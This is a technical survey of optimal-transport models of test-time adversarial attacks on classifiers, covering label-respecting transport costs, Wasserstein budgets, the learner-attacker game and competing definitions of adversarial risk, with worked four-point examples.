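# Optimal-transport adversaries for classification: costs that keep labels fixed, and what they say about an attacker's budget

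## Attacks at test time and the basics of optimal transport

An optimal-transport adversary is a mathematical model of someone who tampers with a classifier's inputs. The model treats the data as mass spread over the space of possible inputs. The attacker shifts this mass towards places where the classifier makes mistakes, at a cost that depends on how much mass moves and how far. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics concerned with making such shifts at the lowest cost.

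Classification is the task of assigning an input x, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. A labelled example is a pair (x, i) of an input and its true class. The data distribution μ is a probability distribution over labelled examples. It splits into parts μ_1, …, μ_K, where μ_i covers the inputs with label i, so the total mass of μ_i is the share of class i in the data.

A classifier f may commit itself to one class for each input, or it may hedge. A probabilistic classifier gives every input x a list of numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x) that are non-negative and add up to 1, and f_i(x) is the probability it assigns to class i. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a probabilistic classifier the loss on the example (x, i) is 1 − f_i(x), which comes to the same thing when f puts all its probability on one class. The risk is the average loss:

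R(f, μ) = Σ_i ∫ (1 − f_i(x)) dμ_i(x)

On a finite data set the integral is just a weighted sum.

The attack happens at test time, after training, when the classifier is in use. The attacker sees a labelled example (x, i) and replaces x with some x′, and the classifier is correct only if it still answers i. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that tiny changes to the input can fool deep neural networks. Researchers have since carried out such attacks outside the laboratory. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, list stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that fool face recognition and voice commands that no human can hear, and they include jailbreaks of large language models among these attacks. Poisoning differs in that the attacker corrupts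 the examples the classifier learns from.

### Four points on a line

Four points on a line, each with weight 1/4, are enough to show how the model works. Class A has points at 0 and 3, and class B has points at 1 and 10. A classifier that answers A near 0 and 3 and B near 1 and 10 gets all four right, so its risk is 0.

Suppose the attacker moves the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leaves the other two alone. A quarter of the data set's total mass is now at 0.5 with label A and another quarter is there with label B, and no classifier can tell them apart. If f gives class A the probability q at 0.5, its loss is 1 − q on the A mass and q on the B mass. Those two points contribute (1 − q)/4 + q/4 = 1/4 to the risk, whatever q is. The attack raises the lowest possible risk from 0 to 1/4.

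### Couplings and transport cost

The attacked distribution ν is the joint distribution of inputs and labels after the attack. In the example, ν puts a quarter of its mass on each of (0.5, A), (3, A), (0.5, B) and (10, B).

A coupling π of μ and ν is a joint distribution that specifies how much mass moves from each original point to each new point. The total mass leaving a point must equal the mass μ assigns to it, and the total mass arriving at a point must equal the mass ν assigns to it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares the two distributions to piles of sand and the coupling to instructions for reshaping one pile into the other. Sand from a single spot may go to several destinations.

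The feature cost c(x, x′) is the price of moving one unit of mass from input x to input x′. A coupling then has a total cost, and the transport cost C(μ, ν) is the smallest total over all couplings. Since the model sets an infinite cost on any move that changes a label, each class travels separately:

C(μ, ν) = Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i), where C(μ_i, ν_i) = min over couplings π of μ_i and ν_i of ∫ c(x, x′) dπ(x, x′)

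Take class A in the example, with plain distance |x − x′| as the feature cost. The original points are 0 and 3 and the new ones are 0.5 and 3. A coupling of two points with two points has only one free number, as Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, works out. Here it can be s, the mass that goes from 0 to 0.5. The remaining 1/4 − s at 0 must then go to 3, the same amount must go from 3 to 0.5 to fill the gap, and s stays put at 3. The total cost is

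0.5s + 3(1/4 − s) + 2.5(1/4 − s) = 1.375 − 5s

with s anywhere between 0 and 1/4. The cheapest choice is s = 1/4, at a cost of 0.125. The crosswise plan with s = 0 produces exactly the same ν_A and costs 1.375, eleven times as much. This is why the definition takes a minimum: many plans lead to the same attacked distribution, and the attacker pays for the cheapest of them. Class B also costs 0.125, for the move from 1 to 0.5, so C(μ, ν) = 0.25.

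On larger finite data sets, finding the optimal coupling is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, because the cost grows in proportion to the mass moved. Peyré traces that assumption to Kantorovich, who had economic planning in mind. If the points lie on a line and the cost is a convex function of x − x′, no solver is needed, because it is optimal to sort both sets of points and match their masses from left to right.

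### Wasserstein distances

Wasserstein distances are transport costs built from a distance. (The name rests on a misattribution, according to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026).) Let d(z, z′) be the distance between the inputs of two labelled examples z and z′ if they share a label, and infinity if they do not. For any finite p ≥ 1,

W_p(μ, ν) = ( min over couplings π of ∫ d(z, z′)^p dπ(z, z′) )^(1/p)

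W_1 is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan. A larger p gives long moves more weight. At the far end stands W_∞, which drops the averaging and takes the largest distance moved:

W_∞(μ, ν) = min over couplings π of the largest d(z, z′) under π

where "largest" ignores moves whose total mass is zero.

In the attack on the four points, half of the mass moves by 0.5 and the other half stays, so W_1 = 0.25 and W_∞ = 0.5. For any finite p ≥ 1, W_p = 0.5 × (1/2)^(1/p), which is about 0.35 for p = 2 and about 0.47 for p = 10. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, in general, W_p never falls as p grows and that its limit is W_∞.

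Two other attacks on the same data show how differently the distances rank the attacker's efforts.

| Attack | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points at 0 and 1 move to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| The point at 10 moves to 9 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All four points move 0.5 to the right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two attacks are equally large in W_1, although one moves a point twice as far as the other ever does. The first and third are equally large in W_∞, although the third moves twice as much mass. A limit on W_∞ therefore caps how far each point can move, while a limit on W_p with finite p lets the attacker move some points farther by moving others less.

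The two kinds of distance also differ computationally. For finite p the quantity to minimise is linear in the coupling, whereas for W_∞ it is not even convex, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. But one can still test whether W_∞ is at most r, since this holds exactly when some coupling moves no mass further than r.

### The game between learner and attacker

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, write the contest as a game:

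inf over f of sup over ν of { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) }

The learner picks any probabilistic classifier f, with no restriction to neural networks or any other form. The attacker picks any distribution ν over labelled examples. R(f, ν) is the risk of f on the attacked data, which the learner wants low and the attacker wants high. C(μ, ν) is the transport cost of turning μ into ν, which counts against the attacker. Capping this cost instead of penalizing it gives a closely related game. Because the "inf" comes before the "sup", the learner commits to f first, and the attacker chooses ν knowing f.

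The attacker can always leave the data distribution unchanged. Then ν = μ, the transport cost is zero, and the payoff is the ordinary risk of f. So the value of the game is at least the lowest error a classifier could reach without an attacker.

With plain distance as the feature cost, the attack that moves the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5 only breaks even against a classifier that is right at 3 and 10, because it adds 0.25 to the risk and costs 0.25. The attacker does better against a classifier that switches outright from A to B at some point b between 0 and 1. The attacker moves the A point from 0 to just past b and the B point from 1 to just before b. The two distances add up to about 1, so the cost is still about 0.25, but both points are now misclassified, which makes the risk 0.5 and the payoff about 0.25.

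The learner can remove this gain by hedging. Let f_A fall evenly from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, climb back to 1 at x = 2, and change no faster than that anywhere else, while staying correct at 3 and 10. Moving a point by a distance t then raises its loss by at most t, which is the transport cost of the move, so no attack yields a net gain and the value of the game is 0. On the same four points, a classifier that commits fully to one class at each x must either switch classes between x = 0 and x = 1 or misclassify one of those two points before any attack. In both cases the value of the game is 0.25.

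Kim and Kwon acknowledge that the game is a toy model of adversarial training as engineers practise it. Real training searches over the parameters of a network, usually with a loss other than 0-1. The game replaces the network with the set of all classifiers and keeps the loss linear, which makes exact answers possible. It gives a lower bound on the worst-case 0-1 risk of every classifier, including networks, but doesn't show whether training will come close to that bound.

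### Why the attacker chooses a distribution

An attack can be described more directly by taking, for each example x, the worst x′ within some fixed distance of x, and averaging the resulting losses. Pydi and Jog consider this adequate for most practical purposes, but they identify two difficulties. The first, a technical one, is that even when the loss is well behaved, the function "worst loss near x" can be so irregular that its average is undefined. The second is that an attacker may randomise, for instance by sending the point at 0 to 0.5 half the time and to −0.5 the other half. A rule that assigns one x′ to each x cannot describe this, but a coupling can, because it may split mass.

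The risk depends only on where the mass ends up and which labels it carries, so ν contains everything the learner needs to know about the attack. Pydi and Jog also show that the attacker who moves single points is a special case of the attacker who moves distributions, in which the limit is on W_∞.

The distributional model can also express budgets that the pointwise one can't, such as a limit on the average movement across the whole data set. It also makes the mathematics easier. For a fixed classifier, R(f, ν) is linear in ν and C(μ, ν) is convex in ν, so the attacker maximises a concave function, whereas finding the worst x′ for a neural network is generally not a concave problem. García Trillos and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the feature cost, the value of the game stays the same if the attacker has to move first.

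### Two origins

The model comes partly from operations research. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programs in 1955, which choose the decision with the best average outcome under a known distribution. Planners seldom know the distribution. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping probabilities and guarding against the worst value in a given set, which can make decisions overly cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation is a middle course that guards against the worst distribution in a given set. Scarf had already solved a problem of this type in 1958, for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and later researchers used sets of distributions close to the observed data. Pflug and Wozabal were the first to measure closeness by transport cost, in a 2007 study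 of portfolio selection.

The other root is research on adversarial examples in machine learning. In 2015, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed training classifiers against such examples. The opponent in operations research is "nature", a stand-in for what the planner does not know, whereas in classification it can be a real person with a target. Classification data also carry labels, which the newsvendor's demand figures lack.

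## Why the attacker may not change labels

An attacker could in principle tamper with an example's label as well as its input. The transport model rules this out with its infinite price on label changes. Written out for two labelled examples (x, i) and (x′, i′), the label-respecting cost is

c̄((x, i), (x′, i′)) = c(x, x′) if i = i′, and ∞ if i ≠ i′

where c is the feature cost. García Trillos and colleagues describe this structure as standard in the literature on adversarial learning.

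If any positive amount of mass changes its label, the total cost of the coupling is infinite. A coupling with finite cost therefore keeps every label and splits into K separate couplings, one for each class. Moves in one class don't affect the cost in another, so each class's cost can be minimized separately, and the transport cost is the sum of these minimum costs.

The attacker can't change the class proportions either. If μ_i and ν_i differ in total mass, no coupling of the two exists and the cost is infinite by definition. Kim and Kwon interpret this as prohibiting attacks on the class distribution.

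### If relabelling were free

If the attacker could change labels at no cost, the best attack would leave every input where it is and give it the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. The K class probabilities at an input add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K and the loss is at least 1 − 1/K. The best classifier would ignore the input and give every class probability 1/K, which holds the loss to exactly 1 − 1/K. The value of the game is therefore 1 − 1/K for any data, however well separated the classes are. This is 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten.

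An attacker who can move inputs anywhere but cannot change their labels does less damage than one who can do both. Such an attacker will move every input to the same point, and the learner will then always predict the largest class. Its error rate is 1 minus that class's share of the data. If 95% of emails are legitimate, the error rate is 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the attacker could also change labels without limit.

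### Labels travel with the mass

Under the rule, mass keeps its label as it moves, so the label at a given place can change. Take the four points on a line again, with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 10, each with weight 1/4. Suppose the attacker swaps the labels at 0 and 1, so that ν puts a quarter of the mass on each of (0, B), (1, A), (3, A) and (10, B). If the transport cost counts only changes to inputs, this attack has zero cost, because no input has moved.

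Under the label-respecting cost with c = |x − x′|, the attacker can still produce the same ν. But because each input must keep its label, the A mass now has to move from 0 to 1 and the B mass from 1 to 0, for a total transport cost of 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) overstates the consequence of giving label changes an infinite transport cost. It states that two distributions are infinitely far apart if they give different labels to the same input with positive probability. The exchange at 0 and 1 is a counterexample, at a distance of 1/2. The paper also infers that every distribution at a finite distance from the data must keep the two classes on separate inputs. This is false too, because moving the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5 puts both labels on one input, at a distance of 0.25 from the data.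 *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) correctly states that distributions at a finite distance from the data can smear the training samples across the input space but cannot flip their labels.

### A finite price for changing a label

Both of those papers prefer a milder rule, in which a change of label costs a finite amount κ on top of the movement:

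c̄((x, i), (x′, i′)) = c(x, x′) + κ if i ≠ i′, and c(x, x′) otherwise

Papers scale the cost of changing a label differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the 2015 paper uses a label cost of κ|y − y′|/2, so a flip costs κ. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) omits the division by two, so a flip costs 2κ.

The effect of a finite κ depends on how the model limits the attacker. The first case is the game in which the transport cost is subtracted from the attacker's gain. When the attacker moves mass from x to x′ and changes its label from i to j, it gains at most 1 per unit of mass, because the 0-1 loss never exceeds 1, and the transport cost is at least κ per unit. If κ ≥ 1, the net gain is therefore at most zero. Leaving the mass at x with label i has no transport cost and gives the attacker 1 − f_i(x) per unit,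 which is never negative. The attacker therefore loses nothing by giving up all label changes, so κ = 1 already has the same effect as κ = ∞.

This argument holds only if the loss is bounded. The log loss used in logistic regression is unbounded, so if the classifier is confident enough, the attacker can gain from flipping a label at any finite cost.

Below 1, the price starts to matter even on trivial data. Take a two-class problem whose data consist of one point with label A, and let q be the probability that the classifier gives to A. The attacker can do nothing and collect 1 − q, or flip the label to B and collect q − κ. The learner does best by making the two equal, which gives

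q = (1 + κ)/2, with value (1 − κ)/2

If the learner uses the same q everywhere, the attacker gains nothing by also moving the point. At κ = 0.4 the best classifier predicts A with probability 0.7 and the value is 0.3, even though the data are unambiguous. With K classes the same calculation gives (1 − κ)(1 − 1/K), which is the free-relabelling value at κ = 0 and falls to zero at κ = 1. Since the attacker can relabel this way at every input of a larger data set, no K-class problem has a value below this.

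If the budget instead limits the average, so that W_1 must stay at or below ρ, the attacker can flip labels on up to a share ρ/κ of the data, because flipping a label in place adds κ per unit of mass to the transport cost. For linear classifiers, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive the same trade-off, in which κ times the average share of flipped labels, plus the average movement, must equal ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the attacker can flip 5% of the labels, so a classifier that was right everywhere then has an error of at least 5%, however far apart the classes lie. Raising κ shrinks this share, but no finite κ brings it to zero.

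If W_∞ is capped at a radius ε, the attacker cannot flip any labels when κ > ε. When κ ≤ ε, the attacker can flip every label, because W_∞ does not limit how much mass can move. The learner's error then returns to 1 − 1/K.

### When a small move changes the true class

García Trillos and colleagues keep labels fixed because, in many applications, it is natural to think that a perturbed input has the same true label as the original. A stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign, and a classifier that reads it as something else has made a mistake. They add that fixing labels is "simply a modeling choice" and that other costs deserve study.

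If the attacker may move inputs far enough, their true labels can change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They looked for small changes that make people see a different digit but leave the classifier's answer the same, and called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit a classifier's sensitivity to irrelevant changes, these exploit its failure to react to changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already drawn this distinction.

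The automated attack finds the image of another digit closest to a test image, allowing small rotations and shifts, and uses it as a guide for altering the original. In one version, no pixel may change by more than a set amount on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed in with untouched digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

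| Largest change per pixel | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The rate was zero on untouched images. So at a radius of 0.4, someone with an image editor can usually change which digit an image shows.

This affects robustness certificates. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a classifier with a proof that it gets at least 87% of the MNIST test set right under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues found that it gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of them (60% in their introduction), and on only 12% of the images altered by hand. They accept that the proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, and many of these images no longer show the original digit.

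Once the radius is too large, fixed labels can therefore penalize a classifier that correctly recognizes the new digit and reward one that keeps predicting the old digit. Such a classifier can do well on real data if the data contain a shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues give a toy example in which a feature worth +1/2 or −1/2 determines the true class, so a move of just over 1/2 changes it. A second feature, worth +1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the class in general but nearly always agrees with it in a cleaned-up data set. A classifier that uses only the second feature keeps its accuracy under moves of up to 0.99, well past the point where the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect something similar happens on MNIST, where the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8.

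The label rule holds by construction if the radius is below the smallest move that changes the true class, so the MNIST results can be blamed on the choice of 0.4. However, that smallest move differs from image to image and from direction to direction. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph that are equally large in Euclidean distance. One replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple and the other adds random noise that nobody can see, so a radius that permits the noise also permits the change of class.

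A better distance, which in the transport model means a better feature cost c, would solve this. Ideally, it would place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, anyone could classify perfectly by keeping one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. In practice, the feature cost is a rough measure of similarity, and the label rule is safest at small radii.

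They also report that training for robustness makes classifiers worse at detecting real changes of class, even when the training radius is below 0.1. On the successful alterations of size 0.3, an undefended network matched the human labels 33% of the time, while a network trained against ordinary attacks of that size never did. This counts against the training method more than the label rule, since a classifier can become too insensitive even if no permitted move changes a true label. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped somewhat, though the undefended network still did better. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that, as of early 2023, no method improved resistance to these attacks while preserving resistance to the ordinary kind.

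### Which label should count

Another response is to keep the attacker's movements the same and change what counts as an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sets out three definitions of error that researchers had been using, sometimes without noticing that they differed. Here h is the classifier and x′ is the moved input.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk of a perfect classifier |
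|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) differs from the true class of x | can be positive |
| Error region | h(x′) differs from the true class of x′ | zero |
| Prediction change | h(x′) differs from h(x) | can be positive |

The transport model with fixed labels uses the corrupted-instance definition, in which a moved input keeps its original label. Under the error-region definition, it would take the true label of its new location. The two definitions agree whenever no permitted move changes the true class. If the classifier is also right on the original inputs, both agree with the prediction-change definition.

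Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, favour the error-region definition, and their best example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and its class depends on whether certain chosen bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, so if the attacker may flip a single bit, a perfect classifier has a fixed-label risk of 1, the worst possible, even though it labels every input correctly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) covers the extreme case in which the attacker can reach the whole input space. The best classifier under fixed labels then gives every input the same label, while under the error-region definition the best classifier is the true labelling.

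Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, acknowledge that a perfect classifier can have positive risk under fixed labels and don't consider this a flaw. For two classes, the risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. If they are closer, the attacker can move members of both to the same input, and even someone who knew the true labelling could not tell which class each had come from. Fixed-label risk is the right measure for some purposes, such as when a bank receives a doctored document and wants to know what the original was.

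The error-region definition is also hard to use in practice, as Gourdeau and colleagues concede, because evaluating it requires knowing the true class of inputs that are not in the data. In their example, the first two bits of every string in the data are equal, and the class is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data can settle which. Once the attacker flips one of these bits, the two candidate rules disagree, so any classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 under one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues generalize this argument to prove that, without assumptions about the data distribution, no interesting family of classification rules is efficiently learnable in this sense, even against an attacker who can change only one bit.

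Fixed labels don't make that example any easier. If both values are equally common, the attacker can turn both 00 and 11 into 01, and the lowest possible risk is again 1/2. But the learner can work this out from the data alone, because the definition only needs the labels of recorded examples. The definition also makes sense when the same input occurs with different labels and so has no single true class. Those are strong reasons for using it in a theory that starts from μ, provided the radius is small enough for the label rule to be believable.

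### Wrong labels and changing class proportions

In both papers, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that recorded labels contain mistakes. They argue that an infinite κ assumes that labels are exact, which is untenable in most applications. They interpret κ as the degree of trust in the training labels and recommend a finite value.

They are describing a different problem. Their set of distributions is meant to cover the gap between a finite sample and the population it came from, whereas the label rule concerns an attacker at test time, who can alter a photograph but not what it is a photograph of. The rule restricts this attacker and lets μ contain any amount of noise, including inputs with two labels. It can't correct μ, so any wrong labels in the sample count as correct in the model.

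The label cost can differ by purpose. Kim and Kwon keep the infinite cost in the game itself, but when they bound the sampling error, they measure the distance between sample and population with a label cost of 1. They need a finite cost there because the class proportions in a sample rarely match those of the population exactly, and with an infinite cost any mismatch would make the distance infinite. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) similarly lets attacks alter only the features but uses a distance between distributions that also takes labels into account.

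Label noise may also do less harm than expected. In the experiments of *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), robust linear classifiers still performed well after the labels of some samples were flipped.

Changes in class proportions are harder to handle, because they do happen in practice and the rule excludes them. If spam rises from 5% of email to 50%, the new distribution is at an infinite distance from the old one even if each kind of message looks the same as before. For a given classifier, though, we can still calculate the new error under attack when the limit is a radius or when the cost is subtracted from the attacker's gain. In both cases, the worst attack on each class doesn't depend on how common that class is, so we can reweight the per-class errors under attack by the new proportions. With errors of 2% on legitimate mail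 and 20% on spam, the overall error rises from 2.9% to 11%. This method fails under an average budget, because the attacker can then shift budget from one class to another.

If the future class proportions are uncertain, the learner can guard against a range of them. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) sets κ = 1 and restricts the class probabilities to intervals. In one version, these are 95% confidence intervals estimated from the labelled sample. This lets the proportions vary by a plausible amount without letting the attacker flip labels freely.

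### Attackers who control one class

So far the attacker has been able to move examples of every class. This is implausible in malware detection, because an attacker wants malware to pass as harmless, but developers of ordinary software have no reason to make their programs look malicious. Fixed labels are still a natural assumption here, since making the malware harmless would defeat the attacker's purpose.

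The model allows for an attacker who controls only some classes, because the total cost is a sum over classes and each class can have its own feature cost c_i. For a class the attacker doesn't control, any movement has infinite cost. For a limit on the radius, Pydi and Jog already define the two-class risk with a separate limit on W_∞ for each class. Setting one of those limits to zero prevents any movement in that class.

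In the four-point example, suppose the attacker controls only class A and has a radius of 0.5. The A point at 0 can get no closer than 0.5 to the B point at 1, and a classifier can still label every point correctly. An attacker who controls both classes can make these points meet at 0.5 and force an error of 1/4. With class A alone, the attacker needs a radius of 1 to force the same error. In general, two classes are safe from an attacker who moves one of them if they lie more than ε apart, but they are safe from an attacker who moves both only if the gap exceeds 2ε. A calculation that lets both classes move can therefore be far too pessimistic about malware.

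Results proved for a single feature cost shared by all classes may not hold when the cost depends on the class. García Trillos and colleagues, for example, assume the same c for every class, so their theorems on three or more classes would need checking before anyone applied them to an attacker who controls only some of the classes.

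## A bounded perturbation radius written as a transport cost

With labels fixed, the feature cost c carries every other assumption about what the attacker can do. Most research on adversarial examples assumes a hard limit, in which the attacker may replace an input x with any x′ within distance ε and with nothing further away. As a feature cost, this limit is

c_ε(x, x′) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and ∞ if d(x, x′) > ε

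Moves inside the radius have zero cost, so the attacker can move every input at once. The cost takes only the values 0 and ∞, so multiplying it by any positive constant changes nothing, and a penalty per unit of transport would have no effect here.

### From the cost to a Wasserstein ball

For any attacked distribution ν, a coupling of μ and ν has cost ∞ under c_ε if any positive amount of mass changes label or moves further than ε, and cost 0 otherwise. The transport cost C(μ, ν) is the minimum over couplings, so it is 0 if at least one coupling keeps all labels and moves no mass further than ε, and ∞ if none does.

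By the test for W_∞ given earlier, such a coupling exists exactly when W_∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε under the label-respecting distance. The test needs a proof on infinite data, because there might be couplings whose longest moves exceed ε by arbitrarily small amounts, but none that stays within ε. Pydi and Jog rule this out by showing that a sequence of couplings whose excess shrinks to zero has a limit that moves no mass further than ε.

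In the game, the attacker maximises R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν). Any ν with infinite cost is worthless to the attacker, and every other ν is free. What remains is

inf over f of sup over ν with W_∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε of R(f, ν)

García Trillos and colleagues write the game in this form. Their theorems apply to it if closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are for images with a fixed number of pixels.

We can also test whether the attacker can reach ν without looking for a coupling. W_∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε holds exactly when, for every class i and every region, μ_i puts no more mass in the region than ν_i puts within ε of it. In the four-point example, with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 10, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker move the point at 0 to 0.5 but not to 0.6. The move to 0.6 fails the test because μ_A has mass 1/4 at 0 and ν_A has none within 0.5 of it.

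### The usual adversarial risk

The usual definition of adversarial risk averages the worst loss in the ball around each input:

R_ε(f, μ) = Σ_i ∫ [ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of (1 − f_i(x′)) ] dμ_i(x)

For a fixed classifier, this equals the attacker's best result in the game. If ν is within reach, some coupling of μ and ν moves no mass further than ε. Mass that starts at x with label i then ends in the ball around x, where its loss is at most the worst loss in that ball. Averaging over the mass gives R(f, ν) ≤ R_ε(f, μ). Conversely, the attacker can send the mass at each x to a point in its ball where the loss is worst, or as close to the worst as desired if no point attains it. The resulting ν is within reach, and its risk equals R_ε(f, μ) or comes arbitrarily close. These two steps prove the equality for a finite data set.

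In the four-point example, suppose a classifier assigns label A below b, B from b to 2, A from 2 to 6 and B above 6, and the attacker can move each point by up to a radius of 0.6. If b = 0.5, the points at 0 and 1 can both cross the boundary at b, so the adversarial risk is 1/2. If b = 0.7, only the point at 1 can cross it, because the point at 0 is too far away, so the risk is 1/4.

No classifier does better than 1/4, because the adversary can still move both points to 0.5. Hedging reduced the value of the game to 0 when the cost was plain distance, but it doesn't help here. The value is 0 for radii below 0.5 and jumps to 1/4 at a radius of 0.5. Shifting the class B point from 1 to 1.01 would return the value at that radius to 0, which suggests why the radius cost is unstable when a sample is used in place of the population.

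The two risks are also equal for continuously differentiable losses on finite-dimensional inputs, as Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) prove in *Adversarial flows*. They also describe attacks that unfold over time. Suppose an attacker moves the data distribution at a speed of at most 1, measured in W_∞, and raises the average loss as fast as possible. Then almost every point moves in the direction that increases its own loss fastest, regardless of how the other points move, and by time ε none has moved further than ε. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, a single step of length ε in this direction is the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that shifts each pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient.

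### When the worst case has no probability

On infinite data, the averaging step can fail. Consider two classes and a classifier that commits itself, and let S be the region where it answers 2. The attacker can make it misclassify a class 1 input if that input lies within ε of some point of S. Write S⊕ε for the set of all such inputs, which is the union of the closed balls of radius ε around the points of S. With Sᶜ for the region where the classifier answers 1, the adversarial risk is

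μ_1(S⊕ε) + μ_2(Sᶜ⊕ε)

A distribution on a continuous space normally assigns mass only to Borel sets, which one can build from open sets using countable unions, countable intersections and complements. But S⊕ε is usually a union of uncountably many balls, and Pydi and Jog show that it can fail to be Borel even when S is Borel.

Their example is three-dimensional. It starts from a Borel set inside a square of side 2ε whose projection onto the square's midline is not a Borel set (such sets exist). Each point of the set is lifted straight up onto a half-cylinder of radius ε whose axis is the midline, and the lifted points form the set S. Every point of S is exactly ε away from its projection on the axis and farther from every other axis point. The expansion S⊕ε therefore meets the axis in the non-Borel projection. If the class 1 data lie along the axis and their distribution is defined only on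 Borel sets, the mass of S⊕ε is undefined.

The remedy is to enlarge the collection from the Borel sets to the universally measurable sets. A set is universally measurable if, for every finite Borel measure, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of measure zero. Pydi and Jog prove that S⊕ε is universally measurable whenever S is Borel, which is enough to define the risk of a given classifier. Proofs about the best classifier often expand a region, shrink it and expand it again, so they need a collection that contains the expansion of each of its members. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) shows that the universally measurable sets have this property. Many earlier papers had searched for the best classifier among Borel sets only, according to *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024).

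Another option is to use open balls, so that the attacker must move each input by strictly less than ε. Any union of open balls is open, so the measurability problem disappears, as *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) points out. However, the matching cost is 0 for moves shorter than ε and ∞ for moves of length exactly ε, and the theorems of García Trillos and colleagues don't allow the cost to jump up in the limit.

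Measurability is not a problem for a neural network with continuous outputs. The region where one output exceeds the other is open and its complement is closed, and the risk is well defined for both. Measurability does matter in theoretical work that optimizes over all classifiers, including very irregular ones, and Pydi and Jog report that ignoring it has led to incorrect proofs in some papers.

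### Competing definitions of the risk

Researchers have also defined the attacker in other ways, and Pydi and Jog work out when the definitions agree. The table compares each with the coupling definition, in which the attacker can pick any distribution ν with W_∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε.

| Definition | What the attacker can do | Same risk as the coupling definition if |
|---|---|---|
| Set expansion | Move each input to the worst point within ε | S is a Borel set |
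| Transport map | Fix one destination within ε for each input | S is a Borel set |
| Random kernel | Draw a destination within ε at random for each input | always, in Euclidean space |
| Closed expansion | Attack any input whose distance to S is at most ε | S is a Borel set and both classes have densities |

The random kernel is closest to the coupling. A kernel gives a probability distribution over destinations for each starting point, and together with μ it determines a coupling. Conversely, a coupling splits into one such distribution per starting point. The two attackers therefore reach the same distributions ν, and Pydi and Jog prove that their risks are equal for any measurable loss.

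A transport map is more restrictive, since it can't split the mass at a single point. This restriction doesn't reduce the loss an attacker can cause against a fixed classifier. If half the mass at x goes to one place and half to another, sending all of it to the place with the higher loss causes at least as much loss overall. The hard part of the proof is choosing the destinations so that the map is measurable.

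Splitting does matter if the attacker moves first. Suppose half of the data is at 0 with label A, a quarter is at −1 with label B, a quarter is at 1 with label B, and the radius is 0.5. An attacker who can split mass moves half of the A mass to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and moves the B points to the same two places. Each place then holds equal amounts of A and B, so the lowest possible error is 1/2. A transport map must send all the A mass to one place, where it can overlap with only one of the B points, so the lowest possible error is 1/4. If the learner moves first, both attackers can force an error of 1/2. The equality in the table therefore applies to a given classifier, and the result that the order of moves doesn't matter depends on allowing the attacker to split mass.

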